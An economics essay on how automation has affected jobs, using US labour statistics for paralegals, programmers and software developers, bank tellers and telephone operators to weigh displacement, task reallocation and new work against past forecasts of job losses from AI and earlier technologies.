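Paralegals organise files, do legal research and draft documents for lawyers. In the 2010s, writers on automation often named them among the occupations AI would replace, because software could now search huge collections of documents for evidence. These writers rarely said how many jobs would go or by when, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a numerical projection, which showed strong growth.

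| Year | US paralegals and legal assistants |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 301,500 |
| 2018, as BLS had projected | 380,800 |
| 2018, actual | 342,900 |
| 2023 | 366,200 |
| 2024 | 376,200 |
| 2034, projected | 376,800 |

The number of paralegals grew by 14 percent between 2008 and 2018, twice as fast as total employment, so predictions that the occupation would disappear were wrong. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected growth of 26 percent, and in 2024 the occupation was still smaller than the bureau had projected for 2018.

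The weak economy after 2008 must explain some of the shortfall in paralegal jobs. Employment of lawyers, like that of American workers as a whole, grew about two-thirds as much as BLS had projected, while paralegal employment grew only about half as much as projected. Document-search software may explain the difference, but so may firms sending document review abroad. Paralegal employment had grown much faster before 2008. In a narrower BLS survey, it rose by 40 percent between 1999 and 2009.

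Document review is also Handel's example of task reallocation. When software mainly searched documents, paralegals could more easily move to other work, such as drafting and research. Language models can help with those tasks too, so paralegals have less other work to move to.

BLS expects generative AI to have a small but noticeable effect on legal jobs. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* identifies paralegals as the legal occupation that generative AI will affect most. It projects that employment will grow 1.2 percent for paralegals and 5.2 percent for lawyers between 2023 and 2033. The next projections, reported in O\*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends*, show paralegal employment almost flat from 2024 to 2034. BLS staff reason that lawyers will still have to check what AI writes and advise clients in person, and can spend any time they save on networking and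 preparing for trials. If this is right, much of the work that remains after automation will go to lawyers rather than paralegals.

### Who gets the remaining work

Travel agents lost most of their work once customers could search for flights and book hotels themselves. Silicon Continent reports that employment at travel agencies is more than 60 percent below its dot-com-era peak. The agents who stayed moved to planning expensive trips for a fee. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano reads this as evidence that automation removed the weak part of the job and kept the strong part, but the average would also rise if the lowest-paid agents left. Either way, there wasn't enough planning work to employ everyone who used to book tickets.

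The remaining work can also go to lower-paid workers. Autor and Thompson expect that if AI can diagnose complex illnesses, nurse practitioners and physician assistants may take on cases that only doctors handle now, where the law allows it. Patients in rural areas could benefit a great deal, but doctors' pay might fall. Firms can instead keep the most expert job intact, and Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that this can eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a law partner whose AI tools review documents may have a better job than before, while the firm hires fewer first-year associates.

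Sometimes an occupation grows while its pay falls, as happened to inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson think such a fall in pay can later reverse. In Amazon's warehouses, software first took over the thinking and left people to lift and carry. Robots may now take over much of the lifting, which would leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

The work left to people may also be temporary. In chess and Go, a person working with a computer could briefly beat either one alone, but then computers improved so much that the person no longer helped. Autor and Thompson suspect that customer service may be going the same way, although the Hangzhou company still needed its human agents after two years with its AI model.

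## New work created by automation: the case of programmers

Task reallocation keeps people busy with work that was already part of the job, but a technology can also create work that nobody did before. In the 1900 US census, Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant. In 1910 both wrote "Inventor, aeroplane". By 1950 the Census Bureau had added airplane designer to its job titles, as Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) recount in *New Frontiers*. People who expect new jobs to replace the ones that AI removes are assuming that this process will continue.

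### Three effects of automation

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo separate three effects of technology on the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the work people lose when machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect is the extra demand for people in the remaining tasks when automation makes production cheaper. The reinstatement effect is the demand for people created by new tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning tasks that are more profitable for a firm to give to people than to machines.

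NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the example of a shirt company that has to divide design, knitting, processing, accounting and sales between people and machines. Suppose each of the five tasks takes 12 minutes per shirt. Machines take over knitting and processing, the price falls and sales rise by a quarter. The company also starts offering made-to-measure shirts, which adds 12 minutes of new work for each one. (The figures are invented.)

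| | Shirts per week | Minutes of labour per shirt | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 |
| With displacement | 1,000 | 36 | 600 |
| With displacement and higher sales | 1,250 | 36 | 750 |
| With the new task as well | 1,250 | 48 | 1,000 |

To keep everyone's hours, the company would have needed 24 minutes of new work per shirt if sales hadn't grown, and none if sales had grown by two-thirds. New tasks therefore have to make up the hours that growth in demand doesn't replace, which takes enough customers who will pay for the new work. People also have to be better value than machines at doing it. If a machine can take the measurements too, the company's hours fall back to 750.

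The forces that make up for jobs lost to automation were weakening before generative AI arrived. Economists have often assumed that new work will always turn up, and in 1891 David Schloss mocked the belief in a fixed amount of work as the "theory of the Lump of Labour". But Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of national income stays constant. In the United States that share has fallen by about a tenth since the early 2000s. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded in 2019 that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because automation had displaced workers faster, the creation of new tasks for them had weakened, and productivity had grown more slowly.

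### Counting new job titles

Census forms ask people to describe their job in their own words. Census staff match each answer to an index of about 35,000 occupational titles, and when several people give a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. In a 2024 study, Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of this index to find new titles, such as mental-health counselor in 1970, fingernail technician in 2000 and cybersecurity analyst in 2018. They checked these by hand and excluded any that only reworded old ones, such as "Software applications developer", since "Software developer" was already in the index.

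The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. These figures are rough because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they assumed that 5 percent of its workers held them.

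For their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues counted workers with new job titles directly, using the titles people had written down. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3 percent of American workers had titles introduced since 1970, which is a large share. The older method gives roughly one in three for the same titles, so the 60 percent figure is probably too high as well. The direct count may be slightly low, because it required a closer match for new titles than for old ones and left out any title that appeared after 2018.

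Much new work has little to do with machines. Job titles such as sommelier and drama therapist came from changing tastes and incomes. Only about a third of the people in new work between 2011 and 2023 had titles linked to technology, according to a language model's classification that the researchers spot-checked.

Automating an occupation doesn't seem to create new work within it. The 2024 study compared the text of US patents with two descriptions of each occupation. Patents that resembled the tasks workers do, such as a 1976 patent for processing mail automatically, counted as automation. Patents that resembled what the occupation produces, such as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, counted as augmentation, which improves or extends workers' output. New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmentation patents, while the number of automation patents made no difference.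 A further test, which used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to isolate cause and effect, gave the same result and also showed that automation reduced employment in the occupation. The method could miss new work that automation creates in a different occupation, such as repairing power looms.

A tool that saves programmers work both automates and augments, because it also lets them build kinds of software that were too expensive before. Patents for such tools therefore don't belong only to the automation category or only to the augmentation category.

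### Programming without programmers

The first programmers wrote instructions in numerical codes specific to each machine. In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant software, now called a compiler, that would produce those instructions from a language closer to ordinary mathematics. IBM's 1954 proposal for Fortran, the first widely used language of this kind, said it would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

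A committee of computer makers and users, backed by the US Defense Department, designed Cobol in 1959 and 1960. Its statements looked like English sentences, partly so that managers with no training could read a program. Managers did not take up programming, and companies hired Cobol specialists instead.

In the 1960s Herbert Simon wrote that it was far more likely "that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. In a post reproduced in Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Ng compares today's advice not to learn to code with Simon's prediction, and expects people to remember it as some of the worst career advice ever given. Ng notes that programming was becoming easier when Simon was writing, as programmers moved from punched cards to keyboards, and argues that this made it a better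 time to start.

Simon was usually more careful than that. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, praises a 1960 paper in which Simon described the machine-aided company of the late 20th century by asking how people's abilities differ from those of machines. Reinstatement depends on much the same comparison. The forecast about programmers went wrong because, for decades, people were still better than machines at much of programming.

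In the early 1980s the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. Despite its title, the book was mostly about a shortage of programmers, which is almost the opposite of predicting that they would lose their jobs. Martin argued that companies were buying computers faster than they could find programmers, so office workers would have to build applications themselves with report generators and simpler languages. He was partly right, since office workers now use spreadsheets for many tasks that would once have needed a program.

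None of these claims had a deadline, which makes them hard to score. They were mostly right about the task, since hardly anyone writes machine instructions by hand any more. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas remarked that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people were using at the time. Each new tool took over a layer of the work, and people kept calling the layer above it programming. The 1950 census had no category for programmers, but by 1999 a government survey of employers counted 528,600.

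### Programmers and developers in the official count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts most people who write software into two occupations. Programmers turn other people's designs into working code, test it and fix mistakes, according to the BLS profile *Computer Programmers*. Developers work out what users need, design the software and plan how its parts fit together. Many also write code, but the BLS profile *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* (August 2026) doesn't treat that as their main responsibility. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, and the median programmer earned $100,390.

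| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 426,700 | about 910,000 |
| 2018 | 250,300 | about 1,370,000 |
| Latest | 121,200 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) |
| Projected | 113,900 (2034) | 1,892,600 (2035) |

The developer figures for 2008 and 2018 come from older editions of BLS's *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, which in 2008 still called developers software engineers. The number of programmers fell 41 percent by 2018, far more than BLS had projected. The agency's projection for 2019 to 2029, which Handel quotes in his BLS study, had 193,800 programmers remaining in 2029, but the actual number was already well below that in 2024.

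Renaming programmers as developers could explain at most two-fifths of the growth in developer jobs. Developers gained about 460,000 jobs in the decade to 2018, while 176,400 programmer jobs disappeared, so most of the growth would remain even if every lost programmer job had become a developer job with the same duties. The two occupations together grew by about 21 percent, three times as fast as total employment. BLS revised its occupational categories in 2010 and again from 2019, so comparisons across those years are approximate.

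The decline in programming jobs was not necessarily due to automation. BLS researchers attributed most of the further decline they expected to offshoring. A programmer who works from a finished design is easier to replace with someone in another country than a developer who has to keep asking customers what they want. So some of the jobs no longer counted in the United States still exist abroad.

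Simon's forecast was wrong if "programmer" means anyone who writes software, as it mostly did when he was writing. Employment in the narrower job of coding from someone else's design has fallen by more than three-quarters since 1999, and his forecast looks much more accurate for people who held that job. BLS thinks some programmers become developers as they gain experience, but employment totals don't track individuals, so they don't show how many became developers and how many left the field.

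### Coding agents and the developers' share

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code write, run and correct code from a written request. By 2026 they were writing much of the code that developers used to write. *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, 2026) quotes the economist Guy Berger, who reported in August 2026 that software developers' share of the US labour force was near its all-time high and rising steeply. Smith adds that, anecdotally, some companies that tried to replace many of their engineers with AI had to hire them back.

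BLS's annual totals show no steep rise in developer jobs up to 2025. The number of developers grew from 1,692,100 in 2023, according to *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, to 1,717,800 in 2025. That 1.5 percent growth matched the growth in BLS's count of all jobs, so developers stayed at 1.01 percent of employment. Berger may still be right about 2026, which these totals don't cover. But developers' share can also rise because other occupations are hiring slowly, or because more technical staff now have "developer" in their job title. The number of programmer jobs fell by 92,700 between 2019 and 2024, equal to about 5 percent of all developers. Retitling that many programmers as developers would visibly raise the share even if no one new were writing software.

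The most pessimistic reasonable reading of the figures is that growth has nearly stopped. The number of developers grew by about 4 percent a year between 2008 and 2018 but by less than 1 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, just as AI coding tools spread. BLS has also lowered its projections. Last year's article projected 1,995,700 developers in 2033, while the August 2026 projection is 1,892,600 in 2035, about 100,000 fewer despite the later date. The total could also hold steady while the number of young developers falls, if older ones stay in their jobs.

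This reading also has a weakness, because two years of slow growth could have other causes, such as the end of a hiring boom. Employment did still grow. If agents have cut the labour needed for each piece of software, as seems likely, companies must be producing a lot more software to keep 1.7 million developers employed.

### Cheaper software, new tasks and the AI boom

Smith attributes developers' rising share to new tasks. Engineers now spend more time working out what the AI should write, checking that it has done so and fitting the result into a product. But BLS lists analysing users' needs and designing, testing and maintaining software among developers' ordinary duties, and developers did all of these before language models. Most of what Smith describes is a shift of time between existing tasks, as with paralegals and document searches. Supervising several agents at once, or designing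 tests to catch mistakes that models typically make, is more plausibly new.

Checking could still become a large source of work. According to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, AI-assisted code may be less secure, which should support demand for testing and information security. But BLS projects that the number of software testers will grow by only 6 percent between 2025 and 2035, more slowly than the number of developers. Some of the new work may be a response to harm. Smith notes that Acemoglu expects AI to create "bad tasks" such as cybercrime. Hiring developers to protect networks from attackers raises employment, but the customers are paying to avoid a loss.

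Cheaper software is another explanation for the recent hiring, and it doesn't require new tasks. BLS staff argue that if AI makes developers more productive, lower prices may lead customers to order more software. Software uses few materials, so labour is most of its cost, and the demand elasticity needed to preserve jobs is closer to one than in most industries. Richmond's rough estimates of elasticity also favour developers. Nobody has yet measured how much of the recent hiring came from lower prices.

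The AI boom also creates work for programmers. BLS expects demand for AI systems, research and consulting to help add 926,700 jobs in professional, scientific and technical services by 2035, and expects developers to find work building AI and robotics software. Companies would need these developers even if coding agents saved no labour. This demand will last as long as companies keep investing heavily in AI, and it is weak evidence about how automation will affect occupations such as accounting, which gain no work from building better models.

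No published figures divide the growth in developer jobs among these causes, but each should have different effects. If cheaper software were the main cause, hiring should rise in finance and manufacturing, which employ 11 and 8 percent of developers, as well as in technology companies. If the AI boom were the main cause, the new jobs would be concentrated in firms building AI and their suppliers, and many would disappear when investment fell. If new tasks were the main cause, employers should be asking for skills that earlier job advertisements didn't mention.

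### Who gets the new work

New work can replace lost jobs in the national total without helping the people who lost them. In the 2026 study, Autor and colleagues found that workers under 30 were the most likely to be in new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in it than high school graduates, after controlling for occupation, industry and county.

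The kind of new work has also changed. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs. More recently, more than four in ten had professional or managerial jobs, and new work for people without a degree has shifted towards health and personal services, which usually pay less. A factory worker displaced in 1950 had a better chance of moving into a new job at similar pay than one displaced today.

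People in new work earn about 1.8 percent more on average than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county. Those whose new job titles are linked to technology earn 3.8 percent more. The premium is largest for titles added since 2000 and has disappeared for those added in the 1970s, probably because the skills stop being scarce as more people learn them. Part of the premium may reflect which workers choose new jobs, since the comparison can't account for every difference in ability.

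New work also depends on location. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) reports that in 1950 the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar ones, with no difference in 1940. The effect is small next to the national average of 7.2 percent, but it suggests that new work grows near the demand for it. A county that loses its main employer lacks that advantage, and offshoring can move new tasks abroad as it did old ones.

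Machines can also take new tasks as they appear. For example, one coding agent can test code that another has written. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation probably creates new tasks for machines, but the researchers can't measure these tasks because the census index lists only the jobs that people report having.

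## Bank tellers: cash machines, then mobile banking

People who doubt that AI will destroy jobs often point to bank tellers. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines (ATMs), and for decades the number of tellers didn't fall. Slow adoption, growing output, task reallocation and new work all contributed. But after 2010 the number of tellers fell steeply.

### Who predicted the end of tellers

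Journalists suggested early on that machines would replace tellers. IBM notes that the New York Times ran the headline "Robot Bank Teller Is Invented" in April 1960. When Chase Manhattan opened an automated bank in Grand Central Terminal, the New York Daily News wrote that the teller seemed to be "a vestige of a past era". The only early number comes second-hand from MX, a financial software company, which cites a 1973 New York Times article saying that ATMs would replace "up to 75 percent" of tellers. MX doesn't say by when.

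The forecast with the clearest deadline came in August 1995, when the consultancy Deloitte & Touche estimated that as many as 450,000 American bank jobs would disappear within five years and half of all branches within ten, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Electronic Banking Will Zap Branches*. The job losses would have been up to a third of the about 1.4 million people then working in banking. The branch forecast clearly failed, because banks were still adding branches in 2005. But Deloitte expected the change to come mainly from online banking rather than from ATMs, which customers had already accepted, and online banking is roughly what emptied the branches after 2010.

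Some people in the industry disagreed at the time. In American Banker's *50% Fewer Branches?*, a Mr. Skolnick said that regulators and politicians would stop banks from abandoning whole neighbourhoods. Access Partnership's *Banking and IT* (1996) reports that Dominic Casserley of McKinsey expected telephone and computer banking to add to branches rather than replace them.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also predicted a decline too early, though a gentler one. It projected a loss of 31,000 tellers in *Occupations losing the largest number of jobs, projected 1998-2008* and 59,000 in *Employment decline in selected occupations, projected 2000-10*. No lasting decline began until about 2010.

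### Tellers per branch

The first American ATM opened in 1969, but customers were slow to use the machines. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) recounts that Citibank spent $50 million on ATMs in 1977, and that a reporter at a Queens branch found most customers still preferred to wait for a teller. Banks had reason to persist, because a transaction cost them 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. According to Econlife (2015), the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, and the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

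The number of tellers doubled from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. But if the counts for different years are comparable, about two-thirds of that growth came before 1985, when there were still few ATMs. From 1985 to 2002, as ATMs spread, the number of tellers grew by only 5 percent, and tellers became a smaller share of all workers. ATMs didn't shrink the occupation in those years, but they may well have nearly stopped its growth.

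To see why the total held up, we can treat branches as the output and split employment in two:

**tellers = branches × tellers per branch**

The average urban branch went from 21 tellers to about 13, a 38 percent drop. To keep the same number of tellers, banks needed about 1.62 times as many branches. Oks quotes David Autor as writing that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent.

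| Tellers per branch | Growth in branches | Change in tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Down 38% | 62% | none |
| Down a third | 50% | none |
| Down a third | 40% | −7% |
| Down 38% | 40% | −13% |

Autor's figures therefore don't quite explain why the number of tellers held steady. Taken at face value, they would mean that urban banks employed slightly fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. He says "more than" for both figures, so the true numbers could balance. Otherwise, branches outside cities may have made up the difference.

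### Why banks opened more branches

The usual explanation is that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. It comes from James Bessen, and the World Economic Forum (2016) repeated it. The economist Timothy Taylor adds in Conversable Economist (2015) that banks also opened more branches because, in the 1980s and 1990s, many states relaxed their limits on how many a bank could open, and where.

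No source here separates the two causes, but counts of bank offices help somewhat. *Do More Banking Offices Mean More Banking Services?* (Osterberg and Sterk, 1997) reports that the number of bank offices rose from 63,167 in 1988 to 71,137 in 1996. Over the same period, the number of offices run by thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly lend for housing, fell from 22,743 to 10,241. The combined total fell by 5 percent. Some of the new bank branches were probably old thrift offices that already employed tellers, so the growth in bank branches alone overstates the new demand for tellers in those years.

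Most of the expansion came later. The Financial Brand, a trade publication, calls the growth in branches from 1995 to 2008 unprecedented and "quite unwarranted based on branch transaction growth". If that is right, banks opened branches to compete for customers, often in places where the law had previously kept them out, and not because cheaper service had led customers to visit more often. ATMs still helped, since a branch with 13 tellers costs less to run than one with 21, but the growth in branches is a weaker example of elastic demand than cotton cloth.

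Britain is a rough comparison because its banks also had cash machines but had no state branching laws to be lifted. The Independent reported in the 1990s that Barclays had grown to 87,000 staff by 1988 and had since lost all the jobs it had added in the previous ten years. These figures cover all bank staff, so they are only weak evidence that tellers might have fared worse if cash machines had come without new freedom to open branches.

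American Banker's *Deregulation, Automation Will Halve Retail Branches Within Decade* reports that Deloitte's international arm cited deregulation as a reason branches would close. Deregulation was later credited with the opposite effect.

### From counting cash to selling

ATMs also changed what tellers did. Autor writes that banks came to value tellers as salespeople who could get to know customers and interest them in credit cards, loans and investments. American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage* describes Bank of Boston training tellers as "swing employees" who could fill in wherever the branch was busy. Selling still seems to have been a small part of the job, since the average head teller earned $19,300 in salary and only $1,300 more in incentives.

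Some of the more skilled work went to other people. In *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997), Craig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that the share of bank staff in professional occupations nearly doubled between 1975 and 1995, from just under 10 percent. Total bank employment fell by more than 6 percent between 1989 and 1996, even though banks were doing more business. Craig attributes the decline to automation, including check-reading scanners and formulas that replaced a loan officer's judgment.

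Banks could shrink without many layoffs because so many workers left anyway. Craig calculates that between a fifth and a quarter of bank workers left the industry each year, while employment fell by only about 1 percent a year. Few of those who left were unemployed the following March, but more than half of those who were had been out of work for at least six months.

### The decline after 2010

Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and banks soon built apps that let customers see their balance, pay bills or deposit a check by photographing it. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that the share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. Oks writes that the number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between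 2008 and 2025.

Published counts of tellers differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs, including part-time ones. It reported 502,700 for 2016, in a profile that CareerPlanner reposted, and 339,200 for 2025, in *Tellers* (August 2026). Data USA's *Tellers* counts people whose occupation is teller, apparently from a Census Bureau household survey. Oks counts only full-time tellers.

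| | What it counts | Start | End | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Jobs, full-time and part-time | 502,700 (2016) | 339,200 (2025) | −33% | −4.3% |
| Data USA | People working as tellers | 397,607 (2014) | 248,195 (2024) | −38% | −4.6% |
| Oks | Full-time tellers | 332,000 (2010) | 164,000 (2022) | −51% | −5.7% |

The series differ by more than 100,000 tellers, but each falls by 4 to 6 percent a year. Mixing them produces errors. For example, Bankrate reports that the number of tellers dropped by "a little more than 8 percent" in a single year, from 502,700 to 481,490. That is a drop of 4 percent, and even this may not be real, because the second number seems to come from a different BLS survey.

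In 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that the number of tellers would fall by 41,700 over ten years. It fell by 163,500 in nine years, almost four times as much. BLS now projects a further fall of 13 percent, to 294,500 in 2035. For that projection to be right, the decline would have to slow to about a third of its recent pace of 4.3 percent a year. If the recent pace continued, about 219,000 teller jobs would be left in 2035.

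BLS gives two reasons for its projection. Customers who use online tools will visit branches less, so banks will close more branches. Each remaining branch will also need fewer tellers, because newer ATMs can do tasks such as issuing debit cards, and one teller can serve customers at several branches by video.

The past decade's job losses can be split in the same way. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* cites a Federal Reserve study that found that the number of branches fell by 19 percent between 2014 and 2024. Data USA's count of tellers fell by 38 percent over the same years. Tellers per branch must therefore have fallen by about 23 percent (0.62/0.81 = 0.77), so thinner staffing eliminated at least as many jobs as branch closures did.

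### Oks's argument

David Oks, a blogger, argues from this history that a machine rarely eliminates a job when it takes over tasks inside an existing process, because people designed that process around human workers and it has many gaps that only a person can fill. In his view, workers lose their jobs when someone builds a new process that makes their tasks unnecessary. An ATM did part of a teller's work, but customers still went to a branch, where a teller could sell them a loan. Banking apps gave customers little reason to visit a branch.

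ATMs reduced the number of tellers per branch, while mobile banking reduced the number of branches customers needed. Mobile banking was a cheaper substitute for the branch itself, as the power loom was for the hand loom. Lowering the cost of running branches couldn't keep them open once customers had stopped wanting them.

But Oks overstates how much it helped tellers that ATMs fitted into the old process. ATMs did displace tellers within each branch. Autor's figures imply that more than a third of urban teller jobs would have gone if the number of urban branches had stayed the same after 1988. Tellers kept their jobs because banks opened more branches, partly thanks to legal changes unrelated to ATMs. Accounting clerks lost jobs, although the bookkeeping process around them also stayed much the same.

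The distinction is also hard to use for forecasting. Deloitte described the new process in 1995 and was still wrong about when customers would adopt it. Congress also had to give electronic signatures the same legal force as ink, Schickling notes, which it did in 2000, and customers then needed a device they liked using. The warning signs were clearer by 2011. When Steve Jobs stepped down from Apple that year, the consultant Brett King wrote an essay for bankers titled "Did Steve Jobs kill your job?", published under the heading *Rude awakening for retail banking*.

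### Other explanations for the decline

Mergers probably explain little of the decline in teller jobs. Craig studied bank acquisitions between 1984 and 1994 and found that, other things being equal, they reduced employment by only 1 to 2 percent. Banks that merge today may have more overlapping branches to close, but those branches are also easier to close because customers now bank on their phones.

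The financial crisis doesn't fit the timing of the decline in teller jobs, since Oks finds roughly as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007. The pandemic fits only part of the decline, because by his count 97,000 of the 168,000 full-time jobs lost by 2022 were gone by 2016. BLS figures show more of the decline happening later. Marketplace (2017), citing BLS, reports a loss of more than 100,000 jobs over the previous decade, compared with the 163,500 lost between 2016 and 2025. Teller jobs were already declining before 2020, but the pandemic may have sped up the decline by pushing customers who still used branches to bank from home.

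Online banking on home computers is a stronger alternative to the iPhone as an explanation for the loss of teller jobs. One reader of Oks's essay commented that online banking was already fairly widespread by 2005, and wondered why it hadn't emptied the branches. One likely reason is that customers still had to take paper checks somewhere to deposit them until they could use phone cameras instead. Phones and computers offer much the same service, so it may be more accurate to blame digital banking in general than the iPhone.

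Improved versions of the ATM, the machine that supposedly spared tellers, also contributed to the reduction in staffing. Marketplace lists them alongside mobile banking as a cause. The available figures don't separate the effect of these machines from the effect of customers visiting branches less.

Finally, some tellers now have the title "universal banker", and they discuss loans and sell products as well as take deposits. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, an analysis for the Burning Glass Institute, says these jobs are in many ways replacing the teller's. If BLS counts universal bankers under another occupation, the fall in the number of tellers overstates the fall in branch work. But the new jobs are not an easy way for tellers to advance, because their pay has dropped from nearly $70,000 in the early 2010s to about $52,000.

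### Who bore the loss

The decline in teller jobs seems to have mostly hurt people who would have become tellers. Kiernan reports that job postings for tellers have dropped by almost two-thirds since 2010, about twice the percentage drop in employment. BLS expects the number of teller jobs to shrink by about 4,500 a year, but it also expects 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation. Banks can therefore cut more teller jobs by not replacing everyone who leaves.

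Mobile banking also created jobs, including for app developers, customer service representatives and cybersecurity analysts, though neither Oks nor Schickling estimates how many. Tellers were unlikely to get the better-paid ones, since 83 percent of tellers have no bachelor's degree. Kiernan finds that only 4 percent of tellers move into higher-paying roles such as loan officer.

### How people use the story now

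Politicians have drawn opposite lessons from tellers. In June 2011 President Obama gave the ATM as an example of businesses getting by with fewer workers, although the number of tellers had held up for decades. Oks quotes Vice President J. D. Vance telling Ross Douthat of the New York Times that there are more tellers today than when the ATM was created, and that they have "pretty good wages".

Oks's claim that there are far fewer tellers is true compared with 2000 or 2010, but Vance was comparing today with the ATM's early days. The result of that comparison depends on the count, since the BLS figure of 339,200 is above the 1970 figure of just under 300,000 and Data USA's 248,195 is below it. Either way, total employment has roughly doubled since 1970, so tellers are a much smaller share of the workforce. Vance is wrong about pay, at least by the usual measure. The median teller earned $43,030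 in May 2025, 16 percent less than the median for all occupations.

Economists and investors now tend to include both cash machines and mobile banking when they discuss tellers. Schickling, chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, argued in August 2026 that AI is still in its "ATM phase", in which it speeds up tasks but leaves the organisation of work mostly intact. He expects serious disruption only if firms redesign their work around AI, as banks did around the phone. The investment firm Marcellus has circulated Oks's essay to help readers think about which jobs AI will make more productive and which it will make irrelevant.

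Schickling's comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because, by his own account, tellers had coped well with ATMs for 30 years before mobile banking arrived. Nothing in their record up to 2010 pointed to what came next. In 2007, when the iPhone went on sale, the number of tellers still made the occupation look secure.

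## Occupations that did disappear

In 1920 about one in 50 working women in the United States was a telephone operator, and the number of operators was still rising. Over the next 20 years AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, replaced most of its local operators with machines. The numbers of elevator operators, photographic process workers and travel agents later declined similarly.

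### The switch to dial telephones

Telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. Their work grew faster than the number of customers, because each new customer could call everyone already on the network. An exchange with 10,000 customers had about 50 million possible pairs of callers. With a dial telephone, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to switches at the exchange, which connected the call without an operator.

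Inventors had a working automatic telephone switching system in the 1890s, but for years AT&T found operators better value. In 1917 its engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities, and the company projected that operator numbers there would fall by up to 80 percent. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940, and the company completed the changeover in 1978.

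Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this uneven timing to measure the effect on workers. They dated the switches from an AT&T list and over 26,000 newspaper pages, then followed 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people through the censuses of 1910 to 1940. They estimated the effect as the change in a city after its switch, minus the change over the same years in similar-sized cities that had not switched.

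The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched to the machines, which removed about 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women. AT&T's projection was therefore roughly right. It was easier to make than most forecasts because the company decided when to adopt the machines and local operators did little besides connect calls.

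For decades, national totals did not show the jobs lost to machines. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 190,000 telephone operators in 1920, 249,000 in 1930, 214,000 in 1940 and 420,000 in 1970. More people had telephones, operators still handled long-distance calls and enquiries, and other firms hired operators for their own switchboards. By 2018, only about 5,000 operators were left. A 1910 prediction that machines would eliminate the occupation within 20 years would have been badly wrong, although the machines already existed.

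### Women who were already operators

Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 individual operators over ten years to find out what happened to them. Most women changed their surname when they married, which made them hard to trace from one census to the next, so the researchers used family trees that people had built on the genealogy website FamilySearch. They compared each operator, where possible, with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

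Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone operators than those whose city had not. For women over 25, the gap was 12 to 14 points, and they were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had a job were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5 percent lower.

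These averages include many women who would have stopped working anyway, so the harm to a woman who wanted to stay was much greater. The sample may also understate the harm, because women without descendants are less likely to appear in a family tree and were probably more likely to make a career of the job. Feigenbaum and Gross weighted the sample to make it more representative, but they could use only what the first census recorded.

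A 1933 government report described 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

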